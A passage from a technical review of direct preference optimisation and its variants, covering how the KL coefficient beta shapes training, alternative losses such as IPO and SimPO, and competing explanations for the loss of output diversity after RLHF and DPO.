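If training had reached the ideal policy, $\beta\Delta$ would be the same in every row, because the raters' preferences are the same, but it rises more than 400-fold. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.0025, a factor of 120, widened the gap only about 12 times, and lowering it further made the gap shrink. At $\beta = 0.0005$ the policy barely moved, although a lower $\beta$ is meant to let it move further.

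Kruzhilov explains the shape with a simple model in which learning on a pair stops once the gradient falls below some threshold $t$. Solving $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = t$ gives

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{t}-1\right)$$

If $\beta$ is below $2t$, the gradient is too small from the start and training has no effect. The gap is widest at $\beta \approx 4.6t$ and narrows above that. With $t$ at about 0.0006, the curve matches the shape of the measured gaps well, but its height has to be scaled down to roughly a third. The fit uses the same sweep that set $t$, so it is more a consistency check than a prediction.

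The optimiser determines how much of this carries over to ordinary DPO. Most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so a factor of $\beta$ common to all the gradients cancels. Kruzhilov works out when the cancellation fails, and it holds comfortably for $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.2. In the AdamW runs on the same model, the policy stayed stuck near the reference model when $\beta$ was one in a million or less, but learned clearly at 0.001. So at typical settings, the dead zone is mostly a problem with SGD. Under Adam, the remaining effect of $\beta$ is to set the gap at which learning slows.

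The proposed repair is to divide the loss by $\beta$ and subtract a constant:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}$$

This loss has the same minimum as DPO, but its gradient is $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which starts at one half for any $\beta$, so the learning rate alone sets the size of the first steps. When Kruzhilov rescaled the learning rate to compensate, the old and new losses gave closely matching runs, and eight paired runs showed no significant difference on benchmarks. This agrees with the algebra, since the change makes tuning easier without changing what the model is trained to learn.

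A second finding, which doesn't depend on the optimiser, is that models with nearly equal validation losses can behave very differently. The DPO loss contains $\beta$ and $\Delta$ only as a product, so a gap of 100 at $\beta = 0.01$ and a gap of 50 at $\beta = 0.02$ give exactly the same loss. Kruzhilov trained sets of models at these two values of $\beta$ on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI-labelled preferences, halving the learning rate when doubling $\beta$. From the first epoch on, their validation losses differed by at most about 0.005, too small a gap to guide a choice between them. Yet the $\beta = 0.01$ models ended with about three times the KL divergence of the $\beta = 0.02$ models, and won 49% of comparisons against 62% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness that corrects for length.

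### Losses that set a target

Some variants of DPO change the loss so that the gap has somewhere to stop. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO). Their starting point is that RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning. On that scale, going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of winning is worth as much as going from 50% to 91%. IPO maximises the probability itself, which can't exceed one, so the KL penalty always has a finite reward to weigh against. The resulting loss for a pair is

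$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \tau\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. Overshooting the target costs as much as falling short by the same amount. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5 nats. With two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, the preferred one then gets 99.3% of the probability even if every rater chose it, and at $\tau = 1$ it gets 62%. In the three-response test, IPO stayed near the reference model when the coefficient was large, as the theory of the KL penalty says it should. Those are tests on toy policies, and the paper left language models to later work.

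With the factor of $\tau$ in front of the square, the first gradient has size 1 for every $\tau$. Kruzhilov writes IPO without this factor, and in that form a smaller coefficient makes the first steps larger, the opposite of its effect in DPO.

Label smoothing keeps the DPO loss but assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, described this version in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. Kruzhilov gives the loss as

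$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

This is the same expression as the average loss for a split vote, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the gap settles at $\log(9)/\beta$. If the gap grows beyond that, the gradient changes sign and shrinks it. The assumed error rate limits confidence equally for all pairs, whether the rejected answer is plainly false or raters could have gone either way.

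SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, has a margin, but the margin works differently. SimPO drops the reference model and scores each response by its average log-probability per token. Writing $|y|$ for the number of tokens in a response, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m - \gamma), \qquad m = \frac{\log\pi(y^+\mid x)}{|y^+|} - \frac{\log\pi(y^-\mid x)}{|y^-|}$$

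In SimPO, the margin $\gamma$ moves the point at which learning slows. The gradient has size $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta m)$, so it drops to half its maximum at $m = \gamma/\beta$, instead of at $m = 0$ without a margin. The margin is a minimum target for $\beta m$, not a stopping point. With one label per pair, the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, as in DPO. If labels split 90/10, the best value of $\beta m$ is 2.2 without a margin and 3.1 with $\gamma = 1$, so a larger margin produces a more confident policy. Because the formula has no reference model, $\beta$ isn't a KL coefficient, and only the starting point and the length of training keep the policy near where it began.

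The next table sets the methods side by side for a coefficient of 0.1. It gives the gap with the lowest average loss.

| Method | All labels agree | Labels split 90/10 | What limits confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Infinite | 22 | Disagreement in the labels, or the end of training |
| IPO | 5 | 4 | The target, $1/(2\tau)$ |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 22 | 15 | The assumed error rate |
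| SimPO (gap per token) | Infinite | Finite, and wider for larger $\gamma$ | Disagreement in the labels, or the end of training |

Of the four, only IPO's gap stays modest at this setting, but its coefficient isn't interchangeable with DPO's. At $\tau = 0.02$, IPO's target gap on a unanimous pair is 25 nats, larger than the target for label smoothing at $\beta = 0.1$.

### Changing beta from pair to pair

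Another group of methods keeps the DPO loss and lets $\beta$ vary. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that the best $\beta$ depends on how informative the preference pairs are. They adjust it for each batch according to data quality, filter out pairs that look like outliers, and report better results than a fixed $\beta$ across several models and datasets. Adam doesn't cancel this adjustment, because it only removes a factor that all the gradients share, and a batch with five times the usual $\beta$ still counts for more than the batches around it.

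*Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) presents DualLoop-DPO, a method that adjusts $\beta$ with two feedback loops. The fast loop multiplies $\beta$ by $1 + 4\tilde{H}$, where $\tilde{H}$ measures how uncertain the model is on the current batch, so that uncertain pairs get a stronger training signal. The slow loop tracks a smoothed estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model and raises the baseline $\beta$ when the estimate is above target.

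Chai justifies the method by saying that a high $\beta$ amplifies updates and makes the policy drift. By that reasoning, the slow loop should make drift worse, because it raises $\beta$ when the policy drifts. The gradient formula suggests how the two loops can coexist. The fast loop acts on pairs whose gap is near zero, where a higher $\beta$ means a larger step, and the slow loop can restrain pairs that the model has already separated, where a higher $\beta$ means a smaller step.

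Two language models acting as judges preferred DualLoop-DPO to a fixed $\beta$ in 86% of comparisons. This evidence is thin because Chai trained on about 300 pairs with one random seed, and the judges disagreed about the method's win rate against β-DPO, which was 91% according to one and 64% according to the other. On a set of safety prompts, judges preferred DualLoop-DPO's answers to those of the untrained starting model only 30.5% of the time.

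*SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fixes a separate $\beta$ for every pair before training begins. Three commercial language models rated each of the 59,960 pairs in its UltraFeedback set on how large the difference in quality was and how confident they were that the label was right. The product of the two ratings sets $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.3. The reasoning is that a false or dangerous answer should affect the model more than a clumsy sentence. The paper proves that this differs from giving important pairs more weight in the loss. A weight multiplies the gradient by the same amount throughout training, while $\beta$ is also inside the logistic function and so affects when the gradient fades.

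That second effect may work against the purpose. The gradient halves by the time the gap reaches 3.7 at $\beta = 0.3$, but not until it reaches 37 at $\beta = 0.03$. A pair involving a serious safety failure therefore starts with a large gradient that soon shrinks, while a pair that differs on a doubtful matter of style starts with a small one that shrinks much more slowly as the gap grows. A long enough run would separate the stylistic pairs most, exaggerating mild preferences as critics of low-$\beta$ training fear, though short runs may never get that far. Compared with a tuned global $\beta$, the method improved length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two of four models. Its clearer advantage is that developers don't need to search for a good $\beta$ for each model.

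### A higher preference score and a weaker model

Developers often compare DPO runs by how strongly the model separates preferred from rejected responses. *Capability Traps in DPO* (ICML 2026) warns that this score can rise while other abilities fall. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) appears to describe the same experiments in more detail. Pollanen trained three open 7-billion-parameter models at thirteen values of $\beta$ from 0.0005 to 0.1, then checked whether they gave right answers higher probability than wrong ones on small sets of questions about logic, arithmetic, formatting and other skills.

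Across the thirteen runs, the correlation between the preference score and the logic result was −0.91 for LLaMA-2 and +0.27 for Mistral. The strong correlation for LLaMA-2 shows that the decline was regular, but even a small decline can produce one. Pollanen elsewhere describes LLaMA-2's logic result as flat, and that result is based on three questions.

Pollanen gives no formula for the score, but common DPO software logs $\beta\Delta$. If these runs did the same, Mistral's score of 8.3 at $\beta = 0.1$ means a gap of 83, and its score of 1.4 at $\beta = 0.0005$ means a gap of 2,800, so the run with the higher score moved less. Ranking models by this score across different values of $\beta$ would then be a mistake for the same reason as ranking them by loss, regardless of how their logic changed.

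Mistral's logic result was positive only in a narrow band around $\beta = 0.01$, which Pollanen likens to a phase transition. The band could easily be noise, because the positive values in the main sweep were between 0.04 and 0.16, and five runs at a nearby $\beta$ had a standard deviation of about 0.13.

Pollanen's experiment on the order of training compared two sets of Mistral runs. One set trained for 200 steps at $\beta = 0.01$, and the other for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Pollanen calls 0.02 the more aggressive value. Averaged over five seeds, the logic result was +0.29 for the first set and −0.12 for the second, and the second set was also worse at formatting. The conference paper's summary describes lasting damage to mathematics and formatting. But the second set had twice as much training, and there was no comparison with 400 steps at 0.01 throughout, so the extra steps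 may have caused the damage rather than the order. Pollanen's advice to test abilities directly and repeat runs with several seeds holds either way.

### Where the lost probability goes

All these losses depend only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair. A gap of 22 nats can arise because the preferred response became more likely, or because it lost 10 nats while the rejected one lost 32. In the second case, most of the probability both responses once had is now on responses that no rater compared.

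In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, of which raters compared only the first two. The IPO loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but doesn't constrain the third. At $\tau = 1$ with a unanimous preference, a policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 62%, 38% and 0% has the same loss as one that gives them 6.2%, 3.8% and 90%. DPO doesn't constrain the third response either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO limits how far the ratio moves but not how far each response's probability moves from the reference model.

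The closed-form optimum fixes the probability of every response, but in a real model the optimiser and the way the network links similar responses determine where the probability goes. It may move to good or poor responses outside the dataset, and it may spread across many responses or concentrate on a single new one. Knowing $\beta$ and the size of the gap on the training pairs isn't enough to tell which of these has happened.

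*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano et al., 2026) describes the extreme case, in which the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response both approach zero. It derives a condition that any replacement for the KL penalty must meet to prevent this, and proposes a loss, SquaredPO, that meets the condition and performs about as well as DPO. *C2-DPO* (Asadi et al., 2026) instead constrains how much probability can leave the pair, and reports better results than standard DPO on several language models.

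## The view that the training objective causes the loss of diversity

Several groups of researchers argue that RLHF and DPO reduce diversity because the best policy under their objectives is itself narrow. On this view, a model trained with unlimited preference data, an error-free reward model and an optimiser that always found the best policy would still give nearly the same answer every time. If they are right, more data and better optimisation only bring the policy closer to a narrow target, and the remedy is to change the objective.

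### Matching the raters' preferences

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make this case in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They want a policy to reproduce the raters' preferences, at least on prompts that have no single right answer. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, a model choosing between the two should pick apples 70% of the time. With Bradley-Terry rewards, the policy that does this for every pair of responses is

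$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

The ideal RLHF policy differs from this in two ways. It divides the reward by $\beta$, which exaggerates preferences when $\beta$ is below 1, and it multiplies the result by the reference model's probability. Xiao and colleagues focus on the reference model, which still influences the policy at $\beta = 1$. If the reference model picks apples 10% of the time, the trained model's odds of picking apples are 1/9 × 7/3, so it picks them only 21% of the time.

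When the reference model assigns almost no probability to a response, the trained policy does too, regardless of the raters' preferences. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. At $\beta = 1$, it can eliminate the majority's choice as easily as the minority's. At a small $\beta$, the exaggerated reward has more influence on the policy, and the minority's choice is more likely than the majority's to be eliminated.

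To measure how unevenly reference models divide probability between two responses, they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open models from Meta. The reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is the reason, since every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. If so, two responses that express the same opinion at different lengths can also have very uneven probabilities, so this is weak evidence that whole opinions disappear.

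Xiao and colleagues next work out which bonus would make the matching policy optimal. They add a term $R(\pi(y))$ to the reward of each response and set the derivative of the objective to zero:

$$r(y) + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) + \lambda = 0$$

In the matching policy, $r(y)$ equals $\log\pi(y)$ plus a constant. The terms $R + \pi R'$ are the derivative of $\pi R$, so that derivative must equal $-\log\pi$ plus a constant. Integrating and dividing by $\pi$ gives

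$$R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The last two terms add the same amount to the objective for every policy, which leaves $-\log\pi$, whose average is the entropy. The objective that matches preferences is therefore the reward plus an entropy bonus with a weight of one, with no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Without that pull, the trained models wrote badly. Perplexity, which is the inverse of the typical probability per token and is low for fluent text, was 2,344 for OPT-1.3B trained this way and about 7 under standard RLHF. For Llama-2-7B the figures were 7.2 and 5.5. The cause is probably the number of meaningless strings. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. For a sensible ten-token answer to be as likely as all the meaningless ones combined, the reward model would have to score them about 108 points lower,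 and reward models are not trained on such strings.

Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold, and keep the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, which only make sense for single-token probabilities. They then measured the KL divergence between the policy's implied preference between two responses and the reward model's. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

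These headline gains come from different settings, $\beta = 1$ for Llama and $\beta = 0.1$ for OPT. At $\beta = 0.1$, Llama improved only from 1.53 to 1.33. A score of 1.57 is still poor, since a policy would get it by always picking a response that the reward model favours 21% of the time. The method improved agreement with the reward model, but diversity is a separate goal, and Llama's output did not become more varied. In the run with the headline score, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 while responses more than doubled in length.

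### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model and attribute the loss of diversity to the double role of $\beta$. They describe the KL penalty as the cause, which is a little misleading, because removing the penalty would make the ideal policy even narrower. Diversity falls because the penalty's entropy term has too little weight at the usual values of $\beta$.

For Soft Preference Learning (SPL), their method with a separate entropy weight $\alpha$, the DPO-style loss for a pair is

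$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPL}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y^+$, the optimum is

$$\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives Xiao and colleagues' matching policy. With $\alpha = 1$ and a positive $\beta$, the policy represents opinions in proportion to their support, except that the reference model still has a weakened influence. SPL is equivalent to DPO with a coefficient of $\alpha$ and a reference model whose log-probabilities are multiplied by $\beta/\alpha$, so it has the same difficulty as DPO with pairs whose labels all agree.

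The first experiment measured diversity against quality. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, on HH-RLHF for 5,000 steps, holding $\beta$ at 0.1 and varying $\alpha/\beta$ from 1 to 11. For each of 500 new prompts, they sampled 16 responses and measured how far apart their meanings were. GPT-4o-mini rated how much the responses disagreed and how varied their content was. They measured quality by the average score from a separate reward model, the likelihood of the responses under the reference model, and the win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests mostly about programming and business.

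SPL had a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a raised sampling temperature in all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure. When Slocum and colleagues combined DPO with samplers that cut off unlikely tokens, SPL still beat every alternative in six of the nine. A smaller test used the 60 statements of the Political Compass questionnaire, with 32 responses to each. Responses from SPL at a ratio of 2 varied in stance about as much as those from DPO at a sampling temperature of 1.4, and were more coherent.

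SPL's quality also declined as $\alpha$ rose, but its responses never became mostly nonsense, even at a ratio of 11. At that ratio, the ideal policy takes the eleventh root of the reference model's probabilities, so it should produce mostly gibberish. The trained models evidently stopped far short of this policy, probably because they started out fluent and trained only on fluent pairs. If the formula for the ideal policy predicts SPL's behaviour this badly, it may not predict DPO's well either.

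The second experiment tested whether variety helps with mathematics. Slocum and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback for one epoch at $\beta = 0.1$, then sampled 128 solutions per problem. They counted a problem as solved if any of the solutions was right. The table covers the hard problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where "hard" means that Mistral-7B-Instruct needed more than 64 attempts.

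| Method | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 1.4% | 16.9% | 48.8% |
| DPO, sampling temperature 1.1 | 1.2% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| DPO, sampling temperature 1.2 | 0.6% | 7.6% | 21.7% |
| SPL, $\alpha/\beta = 1.1$ | 1.2% | 16.3% | 58.3% |
| SPL, $\alpha/\beta = 1.2$ | 0.9% | 12.5% | 43.1% |

With 128 samples per problem, the better SPL model's solve rate was almost ten percentage points higher than DPO's, although its single attempts were right slightly less often. This is because DPO's successes were concentrated on fewer problems. If DPO's chance of solving each hard problem had been 1.4% per attempt, it would have solved 84% of them in 128 attempts. It solved 49%, so it had almost no chance on many of them. Repetition was part of the reason, since 30–40% of the 128 solutions were duplicates, and SPL produced 17% more distinct solutions than DPO on GSM8K.

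SPL's advantage did not extend to easier problems. On medium problems, DPO solved 85.3% with 128 samples and the better SPL model solved 81.1%. On easy problems, DPO was right on the first attempt 34% of the time, against 24% for SPL. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, SPL at a ratio of 1.2 solved 31.9%, compared with 28.0% for DPO and 30.6% for DPO at a sampling temperature of 1.1. When both methods also used min-p sampling, which drops tokens far less likely than the most likely one, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard MATH problems. The GSM8K sample had 200 problems, so if a third of them were hard, SPL's ten-point gain on hard problems amounts to six or seven problems.

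The theory also doesn't easily explain how a winning ratio of only 1.1 could produce the gain. That ratio lowers the ideal odds for an 80% preference from about a million to one to 300,000 to one, a difference no user could notice. SPL may have worked by lowering the odds for much weaker preferences, where they are less extreme, or by slowing training on pairs the model had already separated. All the DPO baselines used $\beta = 0.1$, so these results don't show how much of the gain a larger $\beta$ would have brought without SPL.

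The third experiment measured calibration on two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects. The DPO model was clearly worse calibrated than the fine-tuned model it started from. Raising $\alpha/\beta$ improved calibration until it was better than the starting model's. Accuracy changed little, and ratios slightly above 1 improved it. However, Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary sampling temperature also works well for single-token answers like these. The experiment supports the claim that DPO's policy is too sharp but gives no reason to prefer SPL to a temperature adjustment after training.

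When raters make mistakes, proportional representation reproduces them. The 37% disagreement rate in HH-RLHF would arise if every rater independently picked the worse response about a quarter of the time. With equal reference probabilities, a policy at $\alpha = 1$ would also give the worse response about a quarter of the time. At $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$ it would give the worse response about once in 77,000 responses, because a low coefficient works like a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues suggest that such mistakes are one reason SPL did best at ratios well below the proportional one.

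### Reward gaps and ties

GX-Chen and colleagues extend the argument to rewards of any kind. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the ideal policy at $\beta = 0.001$ prefers the better one by a factor of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.1}{0.001}\right) = \exp(100) \approx 2.7\times 10^{43}$$

The guarantee in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that every response keeps some probability makes no practical difference in this example. However, the example depends on combining graded rewards with a KL coefficient typical of reasoning training. At $\beta = 0.1$, the upper end of the usual range for preference training, the same gap gives a factor of only 2.7.

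In GX-Chen and colleagues' example, one response is familiar and the other is less familiar but has a higher reward. The log-odds of the less familiar response relative to the familiar one are $-1.90 + 0.25/\beta$, so the two are equally likely at $\beta \approx 0.132$. The next table shows the less familiar response's share of their combined probability.

| $\beta$ | Share of the less familiar, higher-reward response |
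| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.15 | 44% |
| 0.132 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 99.99999999% |

In the simulation with 100 possible outputs, the policy's favourite response did switch at a $\beta$ between 0.15 and 0.10. Both good responses stay common over a fairly wide range of $\beta$, but a high $\beta$ also leaves more probability on bad responses. A third good response would generally need a different $\beta$ to become as likely as either of the first two, so a developer can't balance many good responses by tuning $\beta$ alone.

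The final abstract of GX-Chen and colleagues counts equal rewards, under which correct answers keep their reference proportions at any $\beta$, as a second source of collapse. Dymetman (2026) reads the same result more favourably in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. If the reference model is right with probability $A$, the ideal policy is right with probability

$$\mu = \frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - A + A\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

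If the reference model is right 10% of the time, the ideal policy is right 90% of the time at a $\beta$ of 0.23 and 99.96% of the time at 0.1. As $\beta$ falls further, the ideal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed. Of all policies that are always right, the filtered model is the closest to the reference model in KL divergence. If the reference model commonly solves a problem in several ways, so does the filtered model. With right-or-wrong rewards, then, the objective gives a narrow target only if the reference model's correct answers already had little variety.

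### Why a forward-KL penalty does not fix this

Since forward KL has a reputation for covering every mode, it looks like a natural replacement for the reverse-KL penalty. The ideal policy for that penalty, in which $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, gives two responses the odds

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\cdot\frac{\Lambda - r(y_2)}{\Lambda - r(y_1)}$$

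If the rewards are equal, the second fraction is one, and the policy again keeps the reference model's proportions. If they differ, a small $\beta$ lowers $\Lambda$ towards the highest reward, and the response with that reward takes most of the probability. For two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0.9 at $\beta = 0.001$, the odds are 200 to one, far lower than exp(100), but the second response still appears only once in 200 samples.

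The reputation comes from a different use of forward KL, minimising the divergence from a fixed target distribution to the policy. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that maximising reward with a forward-KL penalty is not equivalent to minimising forward KL from any fixed target, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. Xiao and colleagues' criticism also applies, because the reference model's bias carries over to the ideal policy under every f-divergence penalty, a family that includes both directions of KL.

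### Changing the reward to change the target

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), keeps the KL penalty and alters the reward. In each batch, it takes the responses whose reward is above a threshold and chooses as anchor $z$ the one that the reference model finds most likely. It then replaces the reward of every response above the threshold with

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

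Putting this into the formula for the ideal policy cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, so all good responses are equally likely. If one correct proof is fifteen times as common as another under the reference model, the rarer proof's reward is higher by $\beta\log 15$, which is 0.27 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.0027 at $\beta = 0.001$.

This differs from the ideal of proportional representation, because any response above the threshold counts the same, however many people prefer it. Because the equality applies to individual strings of text, a kind of answer that can be worded in more ways would get more total probability, and long answers can be worded in far more ways than short ones. GX-Chen and colleagues don't address this in their theory, though training may stop before it matters.

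In the first test with a language model, Qwen2.5-3B had to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two answers. Many of the MARA runs gave both answers about equally often and still learned the required format.

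In the second test, on open-ended chat, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts, with a reward model as judge, and compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, another standard algorithm. The forward-KL version of MARA produced 4.62 distinct kinds of response per prompt, against 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the untrained model. Its responses also had more varied wording and scored higher on a second reward model. However, diversity of meaning fell from 0.220 before training to 0.193 for both this version and GRPO, and to 0.186 for the reverse-KL version. GRPO also barely reduced the number of distinct kinds of response, so there was little collapse for MARA to prevent.

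### Collapse beyond the target

The result of the 1-or-2 task doesn't follow from GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, under which the ratio of 2s to 1s should stay the same as before training. Most of the ordinary runs settled on 1, which the base model preferred, but some settled on 2. No value of $\beta$ makes 2 the favourite in the ideal policy, so something in the training process must have made these runs overshoot their target.

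Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer an explanation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They study a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes by softmax and follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. The log-odds of two outcomes then change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where the advantage $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the current average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 10%, and the rest of the probability is on wrong answers. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6, but the first gains on the second at a rate of 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12, because it comes up more often. The leader's growing probability then adds to its lead. If chance puts 2 ahead early in a run, the same process favours 2.

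Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that collapse is inevitable, whatever the regularisation. When nearly all answers are right, the advantages of both correct answers approach zero, so in this idealised setting the odds between them still grow without limit, but more and more slowly. A KL penalty also pulls the odds back towards the reference model's, and the exact optimum then keeps those proportions. The argument is strongest for training without a KL penalty, as in Olmo 3's RLVR training.

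Their correction divides each reward by the estimated probability of its outcome, so that rare correct answers count for more. It cut the distance to the desired distribution by about eight-ninths in a two-dimensional grid world, but by less than a third in a four-dimensional one. The method estimates the probability by counting how often the outcome occurs in a group of samples, which works for short answers. In free text every sample is different, so the correction has no effect unless the developer first sorts the responses into categories.

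Dymetman adds that a real model may be unable to represent its target. In a toy example, a policy writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't reproduce the filtered model, but it can make one valid sequence almost certain. The filtered model has an effective number of sequences of about 7. At $\beta = 0.2$, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on one of them. Lowering $\beta$ therefore caused the collapse, although the ideal policy stayed varied. A larger model that could represent the filtered model also collapsed when trained directly at a low $\beta$, but much less when training continued from a solution at a moderate $\beta$.

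Dymetman recommends minimising the forward KL divergence from the filtered model to the policy. Unlike a forward-KL penalty, this objective has a fixed and varied target. In the toy example, the best policy by this measure covers the valid sequences much better, but only 39% of its output is valid, compared with 35% for the base model and nearly 100% for the collapsed policy. *SAGE* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in practice, where weakening or replacing the reverse-KL penalty can raise pass@k but often makes training unstable or lowers accuracy on a single attempt.

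## The view that the training data cause the loss of diversity

A better objective can't restore variety that the training data lack. Some researchers blame the preference pairs for the loss of diversity. If raters like stock answers, a policy that matches their preferences exactly will give stock answers. Others blame the demonstrations, the example answers that a model learns to imitate during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A model that imitates a narrow set of examples will give equally narrow answers.

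### Raters who like familiar text

Zhang and colleagues start from findings in psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters bring this habit to their work, they will reward typical text for being typical. Zhang and colleagues measure typicality by a response's log-probability under the base model, and write the reward as

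$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \omega\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is quality apart from familiarity. The typicality weight $\omega$ sets how much raters reward text for being likely under the base model.

They estimated $\omega$ on HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and used logistic regression to predict which response was rated more helpful, based on the difference in average log-probability per token. The estimate of $\omega$ was 0.57 with log-probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, another open base model, each with a standard error of 0.07. Under the Llama fit, when two responses differed in typicality by one standard deviation, the more typical one had a 59% chance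 of being rated more helpful. A fit to all 28,283 pairs, with correctness as a second predictor, gave estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though. A clear, well-organised answer may be more helpful and more predictable than a muddled one with the same facts. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that improbable text is often defective and that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the likelihood range. Part of the 0.57 may therefore reflect a preference for good writing.

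Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets against five base models. The preferred response was the more likely one in roughly 54–62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because they didn't match these pairs for quality at all. GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so human psychology can't directly explain the result there, though language models may have a similar bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites work that traces model judges' apparent preference for their own writing to a preference for any text they find easy to predict. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preferences as a judge.

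*One Bias After Another* (2026) examines a narrower kind of familiarity, testing whether reward models give higher scores to text that is more likely under one model than under a panel of others. The results suggest a bias toward the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whose outputs are common in preference datasets. A reward model with this bias would favour the style of a particular model family, which may not be typical of human writing.

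### One equation for both views

The effect of the typicality weight follows from the formula for the ideal policy, $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. Since $\exp(\omega\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\beta)$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\omega/\beta}$, substituting the biased reward gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\kappa}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \kappa = 1 + \frac{\omega}{\beta}$$

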